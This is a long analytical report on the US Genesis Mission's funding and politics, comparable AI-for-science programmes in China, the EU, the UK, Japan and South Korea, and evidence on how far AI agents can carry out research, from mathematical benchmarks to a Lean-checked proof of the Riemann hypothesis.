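The Department of Energy wants more than an assistant that needs a person to approve each change. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a shared platform that will "autonomously run and design particle accelerators". If an agent also chose the experiments, the system would be a closed loop.

Other awards follow a similar pattern. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes a project led by the University of Illinois, in which language models trained on chemistry will propose molecules that bind rare-earth metals and release them in response to a voltage, and laboratory experiments will then test the proposals. A Northeastern University project will build an assistant for an accelerator in Michigan and aims to free hundreds of hours a year for research.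 This goal is more useful than most because the facility can measure the hours freed.

Most of the awards are too recent to have produced results. A nine-month project that began in late July 2026 will end around April 2027. Gil said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but they won their awards less than three months after the first Phase I teams, so what they demonstrated must be based largely on earlier work. For MOAT-Core, that work includes the existing assistant.

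The October announcement also introduced a new name for the technology, replacing "AI" almost everywhere with "Super Intelligence", or SI. In July, the title of the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) had still referred to "AI-driven" discovery. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, and none of the projects described here needs one. A team in San Diego, for instance, will expand a database of RNA structures and train "SI models" on it. The project titles, which researchers presumably wrote earlier, still use terms like "AI-enabled digital twin". The new name is therefore not evidence of how capable the systems are.

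The plans for a graduate fellowship, which the department launched on the same day, use the same vocabulary. The order had called for fellowships at national laboratories. This pilot will support about 100 doctoral students at American universities, each of whom will spend time at a company and at a national laboratory or one of its research facilities. They are supposed to finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven. UA.News reports that the universities, not the students, will bear the consequences if someone takes longer. The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* puts the cost at up to $100 million, of which $20 million is for fiscal 2027. Congress would have to approve the rest, so students could start a four-year degree before most of the programme's funding is approved.

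### What do the headline figures measure?

Officials and journalists have given figures for the mission's funding that range from $159 million to $5 billion. Some of these figures overlap, they cover different periods, and several are not for money Congress has approved.

| Figure | What it measures | Form or status |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Partly depends on future budgets |
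| $2.5 billion | Contributions from industry | Computing, access to models and other help |
| $434 million | The Energy Department's first-year total for 297 projects | Includes the $159 million below |
| $159 million | The 12 larger awards of October 2026 | Pays for three-year projects |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Both chambers rejected it |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling in a Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Not law |

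The $5 billion figure is the least certain. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of the contributions. The Energy Department was putting over $250 million into research awards, and NASA expected to contribute over $100 million over the next few years. The Defense Department was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. These total about $1.85 billion, well under half of the $5 billion. The largest amount is from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and Congress had still not passed a budget for that year at the end of November. The White House announcement also does not separate new money from research that the agencies would have funded anyway.

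Industry's $2.5 billion contribution includes computing time, access to AI models, and tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of language models. Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. A team can use such credits to train a model, but not to pay a graduate student or repair a magnet. Their dollar value also depends partly on the prices companies set for their own services. In July, AIP reported contributions of over $800 million from members of the mission's consortium, a group of companies and other partners that grew from about 40 to around 70 members by November. The later $2.5 billion figure may reflect that growth or a broader way of counting.

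The department's research awards for the first year total $434 million, UA.News reports. Subtracting the $159 million for the October awards leaves $275 million, which fits the "over $250 million" that Gil announced in July. The $434 million therefore seems to exclude the $320 million from December 2025 for the cloud and the models. If so, the department has awarded about $754 million in all, some of which it will pay out over several years.

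The number of projects is also a misleading guide to where the money goes, because most of the 297 are small nine-month studies. One nuclear energy project received $60 million over three years, about a fifth of all the money in the July round. The 12 large awards made in October average a little over $13 million each, although the department has not published the individual amounts. That average is far above the size FedScoop reported in March, which was three to five times a small award. The 278 projects from July and the 12 large and six small awards from October add up to 296, not 297, so one project probably joined the list between the two rounds.

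### What has Congress agreed to pay?

The White House requested the $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, mainly to build AI supercomputers. AIP reported that funds for the office would come from money Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy projects under President Biden.

FedScoop reported that both chambers rejected the request, but the Senate's rejection was in a committee draft released on 12 November, not a vote by the full chamber. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Senate had passed none of its 12 spending bills by 24 November. Instead of the requested $1.2 billion, the draft sets a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the request was mostly for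 supercomputers in one office and the ceiling covers a wider range of work.

House appropriators also support the programme but have reservations about its budget. Their bill would give the department's Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in fiscal 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee names the Genesis Mission among the work this would support. But the committee asked for more detail about costs and infrastructure, as AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists, reported in June. The department has had trouble providing this detail. Carl Coe, Wright's chief of staff, said in April that it was hard to define "exactly how much it is we need", according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

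None of this had become law at the start of December. Since 1 October the government had been running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's spending levels, and it was due to expire on 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that, with 11 days left, Congress had enacted none of the 12 annual spending bills. Its leaders had not agreed on another extension, and much of the argument was over money for the war with Iran. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another temporary measure "appears inevitable". Some Democrats wanted it to end in February, and the White House suggested 31 March.

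A further extension would let the department keep funding Genesis from its existing budget, but would probably not provide the supercomputer money. The White House can ask for exceptions to a temporary measure, and did so in November. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists requests for programmes including missile defence, submarines and NASA's Moon programme, but does not mention Genesis. A delay would also leave the final decision to a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

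Gil wants Congress to give the mission more money and establish it in law. He presumably wants a law because any later president could revoke the order that created the mission, which he describes as a "decade-long endeavor".

### Is other research paying for it?

When the Department of Energy reorganised its research offices in late 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, would shrink. "We can't abandon the rest of science," said one longtime observer, who asked not to be named.

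The most specific complaint is that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets for fiscal 2026 would fall by about a third, according to Almeida (2026), in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*. Congress had not asked for such a cut. By Almeida's account, the department moved the money from traditional research grants to its AI programme. His article is a post on a commercial vendor's blog, so it is weak evidence for such a large claim. In a November interview, Gil "pushed back" on broader reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

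Public budget figures partly support the researchers. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, says that most of the money for the platform and the first research awards came from the department's regular annual budget or from funds that laboratories set aside for their own projects, and that some came from the 2025 tax and spending law. Those two rounds of awards came to about $600 million. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, $160 million more than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Even if the whole increase had gone to Genesis, it would have covered only about a quarter of those awards.

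Other scientists did not necessarily lose the remaining $440 million. IFP notes that some of the money went to work that the Office of Science already funded, so part of the programme may be old research under a new name. Money can also return to the same field in another form. MOAT-Core pays for work on accelerators, and an award to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pays for calculations about the particles inside protons and neutrons. A nuclear physicist who uses AI might gain funding, while a colleague could lose a grant that paid for students and an experiment.

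Gil and his critics may therefore mean different things by "diverting". An official who chooses AI projects from a broad research budget has not necessarily taken money that Congress meant for something else, but the effect on scientists who miss out is much the same. The department could settle the question only by publishing what each field received in fiscal 2025 and 2026, with Genesis awards shown separately.

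The proposed cuts for fiscal 2027 are much better documented. The White House asked for $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of 13 per cent by FedScoop's count and about 15 per cent against the $8.4 billion. AAU, which represents leading research universities and so has a direct interest, calculates that the office's main research programmes would lose $890 million, or 34 per cent. Every major discipline except fusion would lose money. If the $1.2 billion for supercomputers came from hydrogen projects, these cuts would not pay for it directly, but they do show which research the administration was willing to give up. The House bill would raise the office's budget.

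The request would also have cut the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, who called the Genesis awards "a good thing to do" but worried about combining them with such a cut. He pointed out that the foundation had spent decades funding research that led to today's AI, and that future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers.

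## What are China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and others building?

Other governments are buying much the same things as the Genesis Mission: computers, data, scientific models and automated laboratories. They differ most in who decides where these resources go. The United States is building one central platform under one department. China's leaders set a direction and expect research bodies and regions to write their own plans. The European Union is linking institutions that its member countries already run, and the United Kingdom is putting a fairly small budget into five chosen fields.

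### China: one policy, many plans

China's current programme starts from the "AI+" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025 as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The cabinet addressed the policy to every ministry and provincial government. They have to work out for themselves what to build and how to pay for it, because the policy calls for more public money for AI without naming a sum.

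Science and technology is the first of the policy's six areas, and its first action is to speed up discovery. For this the cabinet wants large scientific models, research facilities upgraded with AI, and open, shared datasets. A second action is to turn discoveries into products faster. A third covers philosophy and the social sciences, including research on how AI affects human judgement and ethics. The Chinese policy therefore includes, at least on paper, the social sciences that McCray found missing from the American one.

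China's cabinet wants "smart" devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030, but it set no such target for science. Provincial officials can show progress much more easily by counting devices than by counting major discoveries.

Beijing's city authorities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs more than 100 research institutes, have since written plans that closely follow the cabinet's list.

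| The State Council's request (August 2025) | Beijing's plan (June 2026) | The academy's plan (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Large scientific models | Basic theory, general scientific models and models for single fields | A foundation model called Panshi |
| Research facilities upgraded with AI | Upgraded facilities and instruments, plus autonomous laboratories | "Intelligent scientist" systems |
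| Open, shared datasets | Data centres and standardised datasets | Data centres and collections of scientific text |

The most ambitious parts of the programme came later, from the bodies that will have to build them. The cabinet's passage on science mentions neither autonomous laboratories nor AI systems that act as scientists. Beijing put the laboratories at the centre of its plan, and the academy added the AI scientists.

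The Chinese Academy of Sciences published its plan for 2026 to 2030 on 28 September 2026, after two years of work. The plan has a whole chapter on AI, according to *中国科学院发布“十五五”规划* (Lu, 2026), a report in the science ministry's newspaper. The name of the academy's Panshi model means "bedrock", which fits its description of the model as infrastructure for other research. Lu does not explain what an intelligent scientist system would do. Judging by its name, it may be an AI agent that plans and runs studies, but the term could cover anything from a literature assistant to a closed-loop system.

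The academy also wants to use AI to manage its own researchers. It plans to put research management on a single platform, with one centre to allocate resources, another to direct research activity, and a constantly updated "capability map" of what its people and institutes can do. A manager with a battery problem could then find suitable teams across the country. But the system would also give managers more control over what scientists work on. That may not help produce the "zero to one" discoveries the State Council wants, since many such discoveries have come from work that no manager ordered.

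### Beijing's autonomous laboratories

Beijing's plan covers 2026 to 2028 and contains 18 tasks. Its six fields are high-energy physics, materials science, health care, life sciences, quantum technology, and crop and animal breeding.

Zhang Jiahao reported for the news service ECNS that the city wants autonomous laboratories that handle the full research cycle, from forming a hypothesis to testing it. To find a battery electrolyte, for example, one system would read the literature, propose a mixture, make it, test it and decide what to try next. That goes well beyond the Liverpool robot, which worked on a problem people had chosen. The city also proposes a general AI platform to help researchers review literature, design experiments, analyse data and draw conclusions.

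The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) describes a loop between the "dry lab", where computers simulate a material, and the "wet lab", where machines make and measure it. The document also uses "closed-loop" to describe how resources should circulate among institutions, which is unrelated to laboratory automation. Counting uses of the term in China's policy documents would therefore overstate the number of automated laboratory loops.

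The less prominent parts of Beijing's plan may matter more. The city intends to write standards for autonomous laboratories, assess them in tiers and fund them in several ways, including research vouchers. Common standards would let laboratories repeat one another's experiments, and if other regions adopted Beijing's version, the city's laboratories and suppliers would have a head start. The official summary gives no budget for these measures.

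E Weinan, a mathematician and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the plan would be a model for the rest of the country. He chairs the academic committee of the AI for Science Institute in Beijing, which builds the kind of infrastructure the plan favours. A Chinese-language newspaper report on the plan quoted only experts who praised it, so the report doesn't help much in judging whether the plan is realistic.

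E Weinan described his institute's progress at a conference in August 2026. The institute has built a first version of its shared infrastructure, which includes software that extracts knowledge from papers, large simulations and automated closed-loop experiments, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*. He said the core parts were developed in China and under Chinese control, but he expected the institute's intelligent laboratories to achieve "engineering breakthroughs" only between late 2026 and 2027. A city-wide network by 2028 looks ambitious if even this institute is still solving engineering problems.

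He also criticised his own field. He thinks developers can't solve hard problems in basic science by adding scientific abilities to a general-purpose model, because research needs a model with a different architecture. This view is unproven, and many American developers are taking the opposite approach. He complained that AI specialists lead many current projects, when scientists who work on the subject should choose the questions.

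Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong, has a plan for 2026 to 2030. Separate regional plans let China try different arrangements and copy the ones that work, but they can also lead every region to build the same kind of laboratory and compete for the few people who understand both AI and chemistry. To avoid this duplication in computing, the State Council calls for an integrated national network and more use of data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap. The academy is likewise organising its work around seven regional centres, with Beijing, Shanghai and the area around Guangdong at the top.

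China has published plans and released some software, including a first version of Panshi in 2025. Most claims about how well these systems work come from the institutions that made them.

### The European Union's institute without a building

The European Commission has designed a virtual institute, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), to coordinate computing, data, people and grants that mostly belong to others. It chose this design because it can't give orders to research institutes as China's cabinet can. National governments provide most of the public money for research in Europe, and they run or fund most of the universities.

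The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), most of the money is for people, with €75 million going to Networks of Excellence, which link research groups working on related subjects, and doctoral networks, which train students across several countries. Another €3 million pays for a project that connects scientists who use AI. If the €3 million is part of the €107 million, about €29 million is left for everything else.

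The pilot therefore pays for very little computing. The Commission has promised a separate €600 million, also from Horizon Europe, to reserve computing time for researchers at AI gigafactories. These are planned sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and none existed when the Commission made the promise. Once they open, a materials scientist in Portugal could train a model there that no Portuguese university could afford to train.

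The Commission will work with the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU, to give EU-funded projects priority. How projects are prioritised will matter a lot, because companies will want the same chips.

The best-known success of pooled European science is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share an accelerator that few could have built alone. RAISE has no machine of its own that scientists must visit, but it could help countries combine their data. Hospitals, weather services and laboratories in different countries hold records that would be more valuable together. The Commission says RAISE will help scientists find and fill the most important data gaps, but it didn't give a separate figure for this work.

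In the same announcement, the Commission said it wants to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion, and to double the part that goes to AI in science. Horizon Europe runs until 2027 with a largely fixed budget, so more money for AI would probably leave less for other subjects. American physicists have complained about the same trade-off in Genesis.

In 2026 the Commission sought members for a board to advise RAISE, which was still in its pilot phase. The Commission wants to build the permanent version under the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. National governments must agree on that budget unanimously and the European Parliament must approve it, so RAISE depends on their agreement much as Genesis depends on Congress.

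It is too early to expect discoveries from a pilot like RAISE, but its success will also be hard to judge later. So far, the Commission has made measurable promises only about money and access. Its scientific hopes are broad, such as better cancer treatment and earthquake prediction, and it has not set a specific result for RAISE to achieve or a deadline.

### The United Kingdom's five fields

Under its November 2025 strategy for AI in science, the UK government will spend up to £137 million, mostly on engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. Ministers chose these fields because Britain is already strong in them, they fit its industrial policy, and AI seems likely to help.

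If the government divided the money evenly over four years, each field would get about £7 million a year. That would pay for some good research teams, but not for another facility like Liverpool's £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. The government is spending a separate £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers.

The £137 million is easy to count more than once. It comes from the £2 billion that the government had already set aside for its wider AI plan between 2026 and 2030, so the science strategy allocates existing AI money and adds little or nothing to the total. When UKRI, the country's main public research funder, announced its own AI strategy in February 2026 with a "record" £1.6 billion, it listed the £137 million as previously announced.

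Researchers can apply for three sizes of computing grant. The smallest offers up to 10,000 hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI, over three months, equivalent to fewer than five chips running continuously. The next offers between 200,000 and one million hours over six months, or about 230 chips at the upper end. For its missions, the government will also let one project use about 80 per cent of the system for two weeks, up to 1.4 million GPU hours. The first computing call opened alongside the strategy, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy*.

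Under the strategy, UKRI also wants every relevant and useful dataset from its own facilities stored by 2030 in a form that other researchers can find and reuse. It will run three to five trials of ways to collect "dark data", such as unpublished results from failed experiments. Within five years, it aims to have begun training at least 1,000 researchers in both AI and a scientific field.

### A drug in 100 days

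The strategy's first mission is to develop "trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". A drug is trial-ready when its developers have enough evidence to test it in people, and reaching that point normally takes years.

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. The UK government wants AI agents to help by looking for signals in more papers and genetic data than one person could survey. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the target, and change it until it binds strongly and has few other effects. They also have to find out whether the body absorbs it, how quickly it breaks down, and whether it is poisonous. For this stage the government is spending £30 million on a research hub that will develop laboratory models of human tissue, partly to reduce animal testing. Regulators also have to learn when they can trust a computer's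 prediction in place of an experiment.

The government cites as its precedent the Covid-19 vaccine that was available in 63 days. Scientists managed this because they had already spent years developing mRNA technology for other purposes and only had to adapt it to a new virus. The government wants similar platforms ready before the next pandemic. This is a sensible plan for vaccines and perhaps for antibodies, but a conventional drug for a new target has no existing platform to adapt. A standard safety study in animals can also involve a month of dosing before anyone analyses the results.

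The mission's wording also leaves unclear when the 100 days begin. The goal would be far easier to meet if the clock started once researchers had a well-understood target than if it started with a disease nobody understands. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, usually because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. A faster route to the first trial would therefore be valuable, but it would not by itself give patients more working drugs.

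The government is relying on OpenBind, a group of universities, research organisations and companies, to make the binding step more predictable. Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator in Oxfordshire that produces intense X-rays, leads the group. Programs such as AlphaFold do well on structures similar to those they were trained on, but less well on unfamiliar ones. According to Diamond's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone*, AI has had only a "muted" effect on drug discovery so far, mainly because there are too few good measurements of how molecules bind to proteins. Diamond has an interest in saying so because it leads a project to supply those measurements, but the history of the Protein Data Bank supports the argument.

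OpenBind uses X-ray images to show where each compound sits on the protein, and separate tests to measure how strongly it binds. A model needs both to learn which shapes and contacts make a compound bind well. The group also uses automated chemistry and records the results in a consistent format, so that differences in the data are more likely to come from the compounds than from the laboratory.

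OpenBind released its first results in May 2026. They cover 699 compounds on one protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease, and include binding strengths for 601 of the compounds, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). OpenBind published the data with a model trained for that protein, and anyone can use both. The university calls the dataset one of the largest public datasets for a single protein target.

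This is a real result that other scientists can check. But a result for one protein can't show whether a model will work on proteins it has never seen, which is the problem OpenBind was set up to solve. To solve it, OpenBind will need many more targets, and tests on proteins left out of the training data. The group planned further releases and a general model, OpenBind v1. The result is also only partly due to the strategy, because the government first funded OpenBind in June 2025, five months before the strategy appeared. That funding now totals £8 million.

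### What became of the call for autonomous laboratories?

The strategy's first action was an open call for autonomous laboratories, which came out four days after the strategy and offered no funding. *Sovereign AI Open Call* (2025), published by the government unit that supports British AI companies and research, the Sovereign AI Unit, describes the call as "early market engagement", a way for officials to find out who was building such laboratories and what help they wanted. Teams had until 19 December to reply, and the government promised them only further discussions.

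In April 2026, the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* offered grants of £1 million to £9 million for automated laboratories or valuable datasets. The whole round was worth £9 million, enough for nine of the smallest grants or one of the largest. The Materials Innovation Factory cost nine times as much. The fund hoped to follow this round with a programme of up to £160 million over four years, subject to government approval. At that size, the programme would exceed the entire budget of the AI for Science Strategy, so the success of Britain's laboratory plans depends heavily on it.

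The grants can cover all the eligible costs of a university that gives everyone fair access to its laboratory. A company that expects to profit usually gets half and must raise the rest privately. The fund pays only for building and starting up a laboratory, so universities that win a grant will have to find money elsewhere for the technicians, spare parts and chemicals that robots need for years. The government has also promised a framework for deploying AI scientists safely.

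The Sovereign AI Fund also invests directly in companies. Computer Weekly's *Sovereign AI fund supports Hassabis startup, Isomorphic* reported in May 2026 that the drug company Isomorphic Labs was the third company the fund had supported. Isomorphic is based in London but grew out of DeepMind, and both belong to the American company Alphabet. "Sovereign" evidently means having important companies in Britain, whoever owns them. In November the fund backed Potential Sciences, a British start-up that uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

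The government had announced a larger sum in late October, within a year of publishing its strategy. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out £165 million for protection against biological threats, more than the government had promised for all five scientific fields. This includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work on detecting such threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but as with the credits in the Genesis Mission, the value depends on the companies' own prices. The same package gives the Sovereign AI Fund another £60 million to invest in companies.

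### Japan and South Korea

Japan's programme follows the same pattern on a smaller scale than China's. RIKEN, a large government-funded research institute, began developing scientific foundation models for biology and materials in 2024. In August 2025 it announced that Fujitsu and Nvidia would help build FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer for simulation and AI that RIKEN hopes to have working around 2030. South Korea has put more emphasis on computing. In 2025 its national science computing centre, KISTI, ordered a supercomputer with about 8,500 Nvidia processors for researchers in many fields.

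Both countries already make or design advanced electronics, so buying American chips for these machines is a choice to specialise. It shows that a country can have a serious programme without aiming for Chinese-style self-reliance, but it also leaves both countries exposed if the United States changes its export rules.

### How much do the designs differ?

A battery chemist would notice the differences mainly when she needed data, computing or laboratory access. In the United States she would apply to one federal platform and, if officials approved her, find data, models and robots in one place. In Beijing she might use a city laboratory, while a colleague in Guangdong would deal with different facilities and officials. In the EU she would join a network of research groups and apply for time on a shared computer, probably with partners abroad. In Britain she would have more places to apply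 than a climate scientist, because materials science is one of the five fields.

A central platform makes it easiest to impose common formats, which helps when the main obstacle is messy data. It also makes everyone depend on one department and its budget. China's regional plans spread that risk but may waste money on duplication. RAISE can use what Europe already has, though with so many bodies contributing, it may be hard to say who is responsible if it fails. Britain's approach concentrates a limited budget, and its success will depend on whether ministers picked the right fields.

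Britain's five priority fields may not be very distinctive. China also prioritises materials, medicine and quantum technology, and its work on life sciences and breeding overlaps with engineering biology. Fusion, the fifth British field, is a priority for both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Genesis Mission. Each government says it is building on its own strengths, yet their lists are nearly the same. Choosing fields saves Britain money, but its scientists still compete with much larger programmes. Shared datasets such as OpenBind may be a better use of a small budget, because they can influence drug research even if someone else makes the drugs.

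The programmes' budgets are harder to compare than their designs. Britain's £137 million excludes most of its computing, the EU's €107 million pays only for a pilot, and the Chinese announcements give no totals. Ranking the programmes by announced spending would therefore partly measure how openly each government publishes its budget. Their goals can be compared, and Britain's is the easiest to check, whereas Beijing could call itself a "global hub" in 2028 regardless of what its laboratories had found.

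| Programme | Lead body | Money | Main infrastructure | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | About $754 million in awards, partly redirected from existing research budgets | One platform joining supercomputers, data, models and laboratories | Double the productivity of American science within a decade |
| China: academy plan | Chinese Academy of Sciences | No published total | Panshi model, "intelligent scientist" systems, data centres | Become a world-class research institution by 2035 |
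| China: Beijing plan | City authorities | No published total | Autonomous laboratories, scientific models, shared datasets | Become a global hub for AI-driven science by 2028 |
| European Union: RAISE | European Commission | €107 million for the pilot and €600 million for computing time, both from the existing Horizon Europe programme | Research and doctoral networks, time at planned gigafactories | Pool Europe's resources for AI in science, with no numerical scientific target |
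| United Kingdom: AI for Science Strategy | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with UKRI | Up to £137 million from an existing £2 billion AI budget | Public supercomputers, OpenBind, grants for automated laboratories | Trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030 |

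## How much of the research process can AI agents carry out today?

AI agents can now do most of the individual steps in a research workflow when given a well-defined task. They do best at mathematics and calculation, and much worse at choosing a direction, noticing that an approach has failed and deciding when a result is good enough to publish. Evidence is thinnest for physical experiments, although governments are paying for laboratories to run them.

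### Finding what others have done

In October 2025, senior people at OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the solutions came from old research papers, and the staff deleted their posts, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team and had also promoted the claim, later argued that recovering forgotten answers speeds up science too, because it keeps people from working on solved problems. This is a reasonable argument, since a chemist would benefit from learning that someone had already tried her electrolyte. But the episode also shows that even people who know the model well can easily mistake a good literature search for a discovery.

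### Solving theoretical problems

Neil Thompson, who studies computing and AI at MIT, and two colleagues tested six OpenAI models, from o1 to GPT-5.5, on problems from papers published between December 2025 and May 2026 in fields including probability, economics, cosmology and quantum physics. The solutions came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them, and the team blocked their access to the internet. La Nación's *Crece la capacidad de la IA para resolver problemas científicos* reports that the share of problems the best models solved rose from about 2 per cent in mid-2024 to about 35 per cent in mid-2026.

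A large rise in two years on a test like this is good evidence of progress in theoretical research. It is weaker evidence about research as a whole, because scientists had already chosen each question, stated it precisely and found that it had an answer. The test also covered only work that needs no simulations or physical experiments, according to Báo Mới's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo bứt phá trong nghiên cứu khoa học*. A user who gets an answer does not know whether it is among the correct 35 per cent. Gabriel Manso, one of Thompson's co-authors, warned that a model can easily label its answer correct, and that people may doubt it only when they read the whole solution.

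A second test used unsolved mathematical questions. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns, contains many conjectures that its contributors believe but have not proved. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave 492 of them to language models and counted a conjecture as resolved only when a model submitted a proof or disproof that passed verification. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent, at an average cost of $6 to $10 per resolved conjecture. On a smaller set of 100, with a spending limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve the models' results on that set.

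An open conjecture is not always hard, though. The mathematician Terence Tao has made this point about the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions, many of which nobody has studied systematically. The same is probably true of many conjectures in an encyclopedia of sequences.

Models can also fall short because they stop too early. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) compared a language model with a first-year doctoral student on a problem in economic theory. In two of three trials the model made no progress, and in the third it claimed a better result with a proof that appears to be wrong. Its reasoning summaries showed that it had considered searching for solutions by computer, but it did not take the search far enough. The paper rates the model slightly below the student and calls the student's advantage fragile.

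### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. They fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

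If each family answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9 per cent of the problems. That rate is low, but at three hours an attempt it still yields hundreds of results, and it is hard to know which are right. OpenAI had already found correctness hard to establish without expert review when it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, as it reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

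Mathematicians can avoid part of this work by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. One day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. These small numbers depend on how many of the papers anyone had read by then.

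AI-generated solutions to mathematical problems can be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks, choosing which approaches to explore while Claude developed the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof took the use of Lean much further, with about 17 million lines of code and no accompanying paper that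 a person could read.

Lean's organisations certified the proof the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that they had to establish that the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, that the code compiles and proves this statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs to guard against such a bug. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but nobody has to rely on the company's word for the result.

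On the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but no program could accept or reject it. A program can check Alpöge's proof, but no one fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its president said its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

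### Running physical experiments

Laboratories have no way of checking results as quickly or reliably as Lean checks mathematical proofs. Many of the results so far come from machines that search for better settings within limits chosen by people, as the Liverpool robot did. Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale, described a set-up in which a neural network controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom. In one night it can do work that would take a laboratory assistant a week, according to the Russian outlet 72News, citing New Scientist. 72News doesn't report how many experiments were run or what the physicists learned from them.

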